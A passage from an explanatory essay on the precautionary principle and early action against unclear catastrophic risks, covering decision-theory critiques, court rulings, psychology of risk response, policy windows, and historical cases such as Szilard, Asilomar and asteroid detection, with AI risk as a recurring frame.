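- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

This rule applies only when at least one option has an acceptable worst case, so it does not forbid everything. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. For a promising technology, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases that kill millions cares a great deal about what caution would give up, so under Gardiner's rule that person would not have to stop.

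The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by applying the same standard to the remedy as to the danger. Under his requirement of proportionality, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. He also requires people to choose the effective precautions with the fewest side effects. If the evidence for banning a pesticide is no better than the evidence that a ban would spread malaria, regulators need either a stricter knowledge condition or a narrower remedy. Governments chose a narrower remedy for DDT in the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts its use but lets countries spray it against malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

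Careful people can still disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the results are:

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
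|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one people could have made if they had known the facts. Adding iron is at most 5 worse than the best choice, while doing nothing may be 7 worse, so this rule recommends adding iron. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right reading of precaution. An appeal to caution may therefore not settle whether to try a remedy that might not work against a danger that nobody understands.

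Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss another defence of the principle, based on consent. A person may choose to play Russian roulette, but may not force the gamble on someone else, even if the chance of killing that person is one in many millions. This explains why a developer's benefits may not justify a risk to everyone else. Taken literally, the defence would also forbid driving, which exposes other people to a small risk without their consent, so it needs some limit on which risks count.

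### Whether the principle contradicts itself

Martin Peterson, who co-wrote the two puzzles, argued in 2006 that nobody could use the principle to choose consistently between actions. He thought every version implied that if two actions could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should choose the other, unless the chances are negligible. He proved that this conflicts with three conditions on choice taken together. People must be able to rank their options consistently. They must not prefer an option when another does at least as well whatever happens. And some change in the chance of a catastrophe must exactly balance a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.

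Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the proof's logic but rejects its premises. Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but many defenders want the principle most when people can't. Nobody foresaw, for example, that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. A defender of the principle also has no reason to accept the condition about exact balance, because the point of treating catastrophes separately is that ordinary benefits do not make up for them.

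Boyer-Kassem's last reply is that under Peterson's version, we compare actions only by the most likely way each could end in catastrophe. For example, there might be two plans for repairing a leaking nuclear plant (the numbers here are invented). One plan has a single fatal flaw, with a 10% chance of killing the repair team. The other has five, each with a 4% chance of killing the team, and no two can occur together, so the total is 20%. Under Peterson's version, we would compare 10% with 4% and choose the second plan, even though it is twice as likely to kill the team.

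Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, repairs much of the argument. He considers only cases with one possible catastrophe for each option, and he drops the demand for an exact balance. He requires only that some non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be worth accepting for a better chance of ordinary benefits. Most people already accept such trade-offs. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which people support for benefits such as fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses, even if they know that many scholars have warned of catastrophe.

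Anyone who accepts trade-offs of this kind has to add an exception to the precautionary principle. Stefánsson proves that each of the two obvious exceptions violates a reasonable condition on choice.

One clause lets people ignore small increases in risk. Suppose only an increase of at least one percentage point counts, and a country adopts five technologies in turn, each of which adds 0.2 points and brings large benefits. Under the principle, each step leaves the country at least as well off as before. But the five steps together add a full point, so the principle also ranks the final position below the starting one, which violates transitivity. The devil's bargains described earlier work the same way.

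The other clause lets people accept any risk below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and two useful chemicals each have an independent 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator should approve each chemical when judging it alone, but should not approve both together, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. This breaks the condition that one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in every part and the parts do not affect each other. Stefánsson argues that to be sure of avoiding such conflicts, a regulator would have to judge together all the chemicals that anyone will ever propose, which is impossible.

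A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a limit on the total risk and deducting each new approval from it. The order of applications would then matter, since less valuable chemicals might use up the limit before a more valuable one was considered. This is a drawback, but Beckstead and Thomas proved that every rule for tiny probabilities has one. Stefánsson also accepts that defenders may reject one of his conditions. His results do not cover complete ignorance, in which people can't say which outcomes are more likely, though he thinks this almost never happens.

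### Where courts have drawn the line

Judges have had to decide how much evidence justifies a precaution. In December 1998 the European Union banned several antibiotics that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that one of the drugs, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health, and its maker, Pfizer, sued.

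Pfizer first asked the court to suspend the ban until the final judgment, but the court's president refused. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release, he reasoned that a rise in resistance could not be ruled out and would be very serious, because some medicines would stop working against certain bacteria. In the final case (T-13/99), Pfizer argued that officials had made errors in assessing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. According to a summary by the United Nations' environment agency, UNEP (2002), the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

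*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the two limits the court set on the evidence. Officials did not need conclusive proof that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious, but they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified." The judges therefore required something between mere possibility and proof, much as defenders of a "real possibility" standard do.

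The US Supreme Court asked for more evidence in the Benzene case of 1980. Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10, but its policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless somebody proved otherwise. It therefore chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the new limit would have cost about $266 million for equipment, roughly $200 million to run the measures in the first year, and $34 million a year after that. It would have lowered exposure for about 35,000 employees.

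Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit, though not with scientific certainty. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly too small to be significant, but thought a one-in-1,000 chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be large enough.

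The justices disagreed about costs. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Lewis Powell would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits. A year later, in a cotton dust case reproduced in the LSU Law Center's *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards that did not consider*, the court decided that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits when setting limits of this kind.

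The European test requires scientific support for the existence of a danger, while the American test also requires some idea of its size, which is much harder to estimate when it is unclear how the harm would happen. The stricter test can prevent expensive mistakes, but it can also delay measures that turn out to be justified. After losing in court over a limit of one part per million, OSHA estimated the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987. Both cases concerned harms that would leave people alive to correct an error, so neither court had to decide how much evidence to require for a harm that would leave no one alive to do so.

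### Which remedies suit an unclear danger

Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage, and preparing to repair it afterwards. Making a harm less likely usually requires some understanding of how it would happen, which an unclear threat model does not provide. To abstain, people only need to know which activity to avoid, but they give up all its benefits. Preparing to repair the damage is of little use against a catastrophe that nobody survives.

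People facing an unclear danger can often give up a small part of an activity rather than stop it entirely or ignore the danger. In 1983, American health officials had good reason to suspect that blood could carry AIDS, but they only had to discourage high-risk donors, not close the blood banks.

When the evidence is too weak to support an expensive remedy, it could still support a cheaper one that produces more evidence. After the Benzene decision, US regulators found too little evidence of a significant risk in cottonseed mills to justify lower dust limits. According to a Department of Justice brief, the medical experts still unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, which would protect the most susceptible and show how large the risk was.

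For a catastrophe that is a real possibility but has no clear threat model, the principle gives good support to research, monitoring and a duty to report accidents, though the value of information often justifies these anyway. The principle adds more for moderately expensive measures, such as testing a new organism in a sealed laboratory before releasing it, or trying a technology on a small scale first. Under the principle, opponents can argue that such measures cost too much or would not work, but not merely that the danger is unproven.

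A ban or a long halt needs a stronger case. Under the restrictions Gardiner and Steel propose, its supporters would need evidence that the harm could be unacceptable, an alternative people can live with, and reason to think the ban would not create a comparable danger. Taleb and colleagues would ban anything that might cause global ruin, without requiring all of this. Their approach is most convincing for irreversible steps, such as releasing an organism that will breed in the wild, because people who hold back can usually go ahead later. It is less convincing when someone else is likely to take the same step, because a country that abstains alone may give up the benefits and still face the catastrophe.

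## How a concrete problem sets off action

Someone can agree that an unclear danger justifies research and modest precautions, and still do nothing. People and governments tend to act once a problem is concrete, such as a flood on their own street or a tanker running aground. Psychologists and political scientists have studied why through insurance experiments, health campaigns and the histories of particular laws.

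A concrete event can prompt people to act whether or not it gives them a good reason to. It can be a good reason if it shows them that a harm they doubted can happen, but it can also move people who learn nothing new from it. A danger that has not yet produced any such event may be just as serious.

### Paying to avoid an unlikely loss

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at chances of loss from 1% to 90%. Because the researchers set both the odds and the loss, they could compare the bids with the expected loss, which is the chance of loss multiplied by $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1%. The expected loss was then 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

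The researchers then kept the chance at 1% and raised the loss to $40. The split appeared again, and 50 rounds of experience did not close it. McClelland and colleagues say this matches behavior outside the laboratory, where people seem either to dismiss unlikely hazards or to worry about them too much.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with much more money at stake and very small chances of losing it. Many people would still pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people would pay nothing, and the rest would pay more than when the odds were exact. So vague odds do not by themselves make people ignore a danger. But these participants knew exactly what they could lose and were offered a remedy, while people facing an unclear catastrophe often have neither that knowledge nor a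 remedy.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One proposed explanation is that people refuse to pay anything to protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. This would be a de minimis rule, though they probably haven't thought about where to set the threshold.

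Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) give a more sympathetic explanation in *Neglecting Disaster*. People may reasonably decide that finding out how likely a rare event is isn't worth the effort. A homeowner who guesses that floods are too rare to matter will not spend a day studying flood maps, and so will not discover that the guess was wrong. Insurers and regulators can help by doing some of this work for everyone.

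The way a risk is described may also affect whether people act on it. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years is about 26%. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) suggests that giving people the 30-year figure could lead more of them to buy flood insurance, though whether the effect would last was an open question. Both figures describe the same risk, so anyone who would buy insurance given one figure but not the other is reacting to the description.

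The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% after a flood and returned to its earlier level within nine years. The danger of flooding does not rise and fall in this way, so people were probably responding to how well they remembered the last flood.

### Whether a threat moves people who have nothing to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice, such as a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet. Health researchers have argued for decades about whether such messages work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Part of the dispute is about how people respond to a threat when they aren't assured that they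 can do anything about it.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 groups of participants, 27,372 people in all. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a more frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average difference was 0.29 times the typical spread within a group (*d* = 0.29), which means the average person who saw the more frightening message was more in line with its advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

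The effect was about twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement (*d* = 0.43) as when it did not (*d* = 0.21). An efficacy statement assures people that they can take the recommended step or that it will work. Fear appeals also worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no detectable effect, though the evidence came from only 21 groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

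Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a different conclusion by being much stricter about which studies to count. They included only experiments that measured what people did afterwards and that varied the threat and the efficacy information independently, so that some people got both, some one and some neither. Only six studies qualified. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy information changed it only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

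The two analyses disagree about whether a threat alone has any effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but much of it measures attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. They also compared messages with efficacy statements in some studies to messages without them in others, and those studies may have differed in other ways. When a message stressed only how severe a harm would be, they found effects on attitudes and intentions but no clear effect on behaviour. The stricter analysis fits the question better, but its six studies are too few to rule out a small effect.

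Newer research has not settled the matter. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, which covers 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

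Both analyses support the view that a threat moves people more when they believe in a remedy. But neither covers a danger for which no remedy exists, because every fear appeal recommends something. Even a smoker who sees a warning with no advice about how to quit knows that quitting is possible. If the trend in these studies holds, warnings about a catastrophe with no known remedy will probably produce little action. That would not show that the danger is small, but it would be a reason for people who give such warnings to ask for something definite, even if only money for research.

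### Plans with a trigger

Even people who want to act often don't get round to it. Psychologists have found that it helps to decide beforehand what to do and what will prompt it, as in "if I finish breakfast tomorrow, I will ring the clinic." They call these if-then plans implementation intentions.

In *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) combined 642 tests of planning and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were strongly motivated to reach the goal. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the average effect as 0.36 over all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour alone. One correction for research biases, such as journals' tendency to publish striking results, reduced the overall average to 0.15.

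Field trials have given very different results. At a medical practice in rural England, researchers asked some women to write down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of them had attended, compared with 69% of the control group. But the trial included only 114 women, and nearly all of them already wanted to go. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, a trial with 287,228 registered Democrats tested phone calls that asked voters when they would vote and where they would be coming from. Turnout was 43.8% among people the callers tried to reach and 42.9% among people they left alone. Some of that difference may have come from being reminded to vote rather than from making a plan.

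A good plan includes a signal that people can recognise. "If I have time, I will study" leaves the person to decide whether they have time, which is the hardest part. "If the danger becomes serious, we will act" has the same fault. AI companies have tried to avoid it by promising specific measures if their models show particular abilities. But the experiments on individuals are only weak evidence that this will work. A woman who plans to book a screening after breakfast has no reason to dispute whether she has finished breakfast, but a company that would lose money by acting may well dispute whether the signal has appeared.

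### People who watch each other

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then blew smoke in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 left to report the smoke within six minutes. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had acted as the lone students did, at least one of the three would have reported it about 98% of the time. Ten other students each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it.

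Latané and Darley thought people took each other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Students who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam or fumes from the air conditioning, and two guessed it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Yudkowsky, arguing that AI will have no fire alarm, puts more weight on embarrassment, which an alarm removes by making it socially safe to leave. He points out that people leave when an alarm rings, even though he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door.

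Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI, doubts that alarms do this even for fires. Grace (2021) describes a filmed repeat of the experiment that added a fire alarm, and people sitting with calm actors still stayed. She thinks alarms help mainly by alerting people who have not noticed the fire, such as those asleep. People also leave dormitories and schools because someone in authority requires it. Whoever wrote the rule did so long before any fire, when caution did not look like fear.

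Grace also argues that people often act on ambiguous risks without an alarm. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the theory that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them, but the Academy was following up concerns that a few scientists already had. In her account, fear of embarrassment slows people down but doesn't stop them from acting. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else goes to look, and concern spreads as the evidence comes in.

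One reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* commented that the scarcity of alarms is itself the problem. Alarms are expensive to set up, so we should not expect one for a risk that nobody has spent money on. Grace partly agrees, since she stresses that people build fire alarms and could build one for AI.

Her examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not how often they do, since risks that nobody acted on are harder to recall. Yudkowsky's analogy also has a weak basis. Latané and Darley watched a few dozen students for six minutes, while people have been arguing about AI for decades and have had time to change each other's minds. On either view, people will respond more slowly than the evidence alone would justify. In terms of warning time and lead time, this means a long *D*, the time spent arguing after the first sign, which is a reason to start early on preparations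 that take a long time.

### How governments come to act

Government officials can also agree that a problem is serious and still have no law ready that enough of them will vote for. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes how issues reach the top of the US government's agenda, drawing on 247 interviews about health and transport policy between 1976 and 1979. Kingdon identifies three "streams" that run largely separately. Problems come to officials' attention through statistics, crises or complaints. Specialists work on proposals, often for years. Political conditions change with elections and the public mood. A major change becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon calls a policy window, which usually closes quickly.

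In this account, the solution often exists before the problem it ends up solving. Supporters of public transport in American cities proposed much the same buses and trains first as an answer to traffic jams, then as an answer to pollution when that became the leading concern, and then as a way to save energy during the oil crisis.

Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied the crises that open these windows. In *After Disaster* (1997) he calls them focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and become known to the public and policymakers at the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster's effect on policy depended heavily on who was ready to use it. An organised community of scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press for stronger buildings and more research.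 There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and the debate after them was mostly about relief for victims.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how much a disaster can speed up existing work. Congress had argued about a general law on oil spills for about fifteen years without passing one. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Everyone involved already knew that tankers could run aground. The spill was some evidence that the danger was worse than the industry had claimed, but it mainly made further delay politically damaging.

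So a sudden event favours solutions prepared beforehand. If public attention lasts a year and a workable law takes three years to draft, people who start drafting on the day of the disaster will finish after attention has faded. Early work on an unclear danger can therefore be useful even if nobody adopts its results at first. Unlike the flood barrier discussed earlier, which had to be ready before the harm, a prepared law may be adopted after a smaller disaster, in time for a larger one.

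However, the ready solution may not fit the problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a drug law that October. It strengthened safety controls, but its best-known rule made companies prove that their drugs worked, which Kefauver had already proposed. That rule didn't address the thalidomide problem, because the drug did work as a sedative and US regulators had never approved it. The rule was probably good, but people with worse ideas can use a crisis in the same way.

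Kingdon's account is hard to test, because one can say that the streams met whenever a law passes and that they didn't whenever one fails. Birkland's later work on what governments learn from disasters also found that many disasters change very little. These studies describe convincingly how laws pass after a crisis, but they can't be used to predict which crisis will lead to one. Catastrophic risks add a further difficulty, because a first disaster can lead to a law only if it leaves a working government behind.

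### When technologists hold themselves back

Scientists and companies sometimes restrict their own work before any government makes them. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. Self-governance was more likely when the risk was prominent, when the field was small, and when the government looked ready to step in if nobody else did.

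Another of the six was the physicists' attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1936 he assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues saw any need for secrecy while no one knew of an element that would sustain such a reaction. After the discovery of fission made a chain reaction plausible, several physicists in America agreed in early 1939 to delay publishing. A French team refused and published its results, and American physicists did not organise effective secrecy until 1940. Szilard's fear rested on much the same idea as in 1933, but by 1939 his colleagues could see a physical process that might make it come true.

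A danger can become concrete in this way without anyone being hurt. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home in London. Three years later, some of the largest companies that make DNA to order agreed on common rules for checking orders and customers. The article was one of the reasons, because it demonstrated one step of a scenario that people could previously have called far-fetched.

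A demonstration like this also gives people a better reason to act than a vivid description does, because it is evidence that part of the danger is real. For someone worried about an unclear risk, looking for such a demonstration may be more useful than repeating the warning. If the search keeps failing, that should make the person somewhat less worried.

Six cases in which people held back cannot show how often a prominent risk leads to restraint, because they leave out the times when everyone saw the danger and carried on. The 1939 attempt at secrecy also shows how easily such efforts fail if one group refuses to join.

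### Whether abstract concern crowds out concrete problems

If concrete problems move people to act, talk of distant catastrophe might seem to waste attention that could go to present harms. This is the Distraction Argument again, and researchers have tested part of it for AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People were much more concerned about present harms whichever headlines they read.

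Hoes does not seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her summary of the study, which calls existential risk "sci-fi doom," and argues that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result. In an announcement from the University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

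That caution is justified because the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not how newspapers fill their pages or how legislators use their time. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends its only free afternoon on one bill cannot spend it on another. The results are strong evidence against the claim that one worry drives out another, but much weaker evidence about budgets and timetables.

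The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have a "finite pool of worry," so that worrying more about one danger leaves them less able to worry about others. Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change. Her evidence included Argentine farmers, who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because a new, concrete danger reached almost everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020, and found very little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used Twitter posts and surveys from several countries to measure worry and attention separately. When people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change,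 but they did not worry less about it. People who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about climate change.

Attention seems limited, and worry much less so. But in the pandemic the immediate danger took attention away from the slower one, the reverse of what the Distraction Argument predicts. The studies of disasters and fear appeals would lead us to expect this, since a concrete problem that people can do something about draws more attention. Work on present harms may still lose money or staff to work on distant catastrophes, but showing that would require tracing where the money and staff would otherwise have gone.

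## What happened when people acted early

Most people act only once a problem is concrete, but a few have tried to deal with a danger years before that. Their results are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether acting that early is worthwhile.

### A search for examples

People who work on AI risk often have to make complicated predictions decades ahead, and they can seldom tell whether they are on the right track. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for past efforts with the same handicaps, to learn whether such efforts tend to fail or whether people rarely try. Rick Korzekwa, who carried out the survey, looked for cases with seven features:

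- People acted many years before they expected the danger.
- The danger was new, so they could not reuse an old solution.
- Most scientists had not taken up the concern.
- The solution depended on a complicated prediction.
- The solution was of little use for anything else.
- People had little feedback on whether their work was succeeding.
- The danger was severe and of global importance.

Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, scored its features out of 10 and took a weighted average. How many years in advance people acted made up almost half of the weight, and the lack of feedback almost a quarter. For comparison, Leo Szilard's work on nuclear weapons scored 7.24, and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering scored 5.70. Katja Grace had already studied both cases in depth.

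None of the new cases scored higher than Szilard's. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes came closest, at 7.11. Repairs for the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000, scored 5.76.

These scores are very rough. In more than half of the cases, Korzekwa's upper estimate was higher than Szilard's score. Half an hour also leaves room for mistakes. According to AI Impacts, Fleming spoke more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci in patients by 1942, so he was partly describing an existing problem.

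The survey's most interesting finding is that some people who seemed to have only one chance to get things right still had feedback to learn from. Those preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who fortified the Alps against invasion, could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common, in which case people preparing for advanced AI will probably get some too. It also suggests that AI may be a rare exception, because people might have only one chance to control a system more capable than they are. The survey isn't enough to tell which is right. But in both examples the feedback came from smaller or more distant versions of the same danger, so it makes sense to ask whether a new danger has such versions. Today's AI models may present a smaller version of the danger from advanced AI, though nobody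 knows how well lessons from them will apply to much more capable systems.

### Szilard's patent and his campaign for secrecy

In 1934 physicists knew that a neutron could change the nucleus of an atom. Szilard reasoned that if a reaction started by one neutron released more than one, it could set off a chain reaction and perhaps power a bomb. He did not know whether any such reaction existed. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says that Szilard had the wrong mechanism in mind and planned to start his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. No experiment supported Szilard's speculations, and Wellerstein thinks that people who took him for a crank at the time may have been right.

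Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The War Office turned down his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty later agreed to it, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted officials to take an interest and pay for research. The patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study Grace did for the institute, finds it unclear which he intended.

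Szilard's years of thinking were more useful than his patent. When physicists announced the discovery of fission in early 1939, he quickly saw that this might be the reaction he had been looking for. He set up a small experiment to check for extra neutrons and began the campaign for secrecy described earlier. British and Danish physicists joined the Americans in holding back, but Frédéric Joliot's team in France published a paper estimating 3.5 neutrons per fission, one more than the modern figure. According to MIRI, that paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

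The campaign still led physicists to begin screening papers for sensitive results, and this screening gradually became part of the wartime secrecy around the atomic bomb. MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, since Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

Wellerstein also doubts that the letter Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 made much difference. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments. The push to build a bomb came after 1941, when British scientists convinced Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, that it was feasible.

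Szilard's earliest step therefore achieved the least. Having somebody who had already thought about the problem when the missing fact became known helped most. Early action against one danger can also help to create another. Szilard responded to the threat of a German bomb by encouraging an American one, and in 1945 he petitioned against using it on Japan.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, but they did not know whether a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer in people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop such experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,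 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science.

The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 140 people attended, including lawyers, journalists, government officials and five scientists from the Soviet Union, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). They agreed that research should resume under restrictions, with more containment for experiments that looked riskier. American guidelines soon reflected their recommendations.

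Twenty years later, Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By then, most experts agreed with those who had said in 1975 that there was no risk. Regulators relaxed the rules over the years and the safety record stayed clean, so the alarm was probably false, and the precautions were probably not what kept people safe.

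Acting early also did little to hold back research. The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists could loosen the restrictions as they learned more. A government that had banned the technique permanently in 1974 would have given up genetically engineered insulin, which reached patients in 1982.

A voluntary pause works only if everyone respects it. Vermeer contrasts Asilomar with the editing of human embryos. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to genetic changes that children would pass on to their descendants. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. The scientist went to prison, but only after the babies were born.

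Asilomar scores fairly low in the AI Impacts survey, partly because laboratories could already do the experiments, so any danger was immediate. The case is therefore better evidence for acting while a danger is unclear than for acting decades in advance.

### Looking for asteroids

People understood the harm an asteroid impact could do long before they had a way to prevent one. In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, published evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. The chance of a large impact in any one century was tiny, but nobody knew whether an asteroid was already on its way.

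In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It reached that target a couple of years late, and none of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Large asteroids still hit the Earth as often on average as before, but only an undiscovered one could now take people by surprise. Leaving comets aside, the survey has therefore removed roughly nine-tenths of the risk over that period by observation alone.

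Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by then astronomers had found only about 40%. In September 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

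The system has since had a real alarm. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, big enough to destroy a city but not to threaten civilisation. The chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. Astronomers ruled out an impact in February 2025.

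A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal for these estimates. Early observations leave a wide band of possible positions for the object, with the Earth inside it. As new observations narrow the band, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rises. Usually the band then narrows until it no longer includes the Earth, and the probability drops to almost zero.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, most people assumed that nobody would see the asteroid again until 2028. But astronomers worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to detect it in February 2026, and those observations showed that it will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres.

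The work on asteroids has gone better than Szilard's efforts or the pause in genetic engineering, and it is good evidence against ignoring a danger just because it is unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about unclear dangers, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion and check it against each new observation.

### A warning about organisms that do not exist

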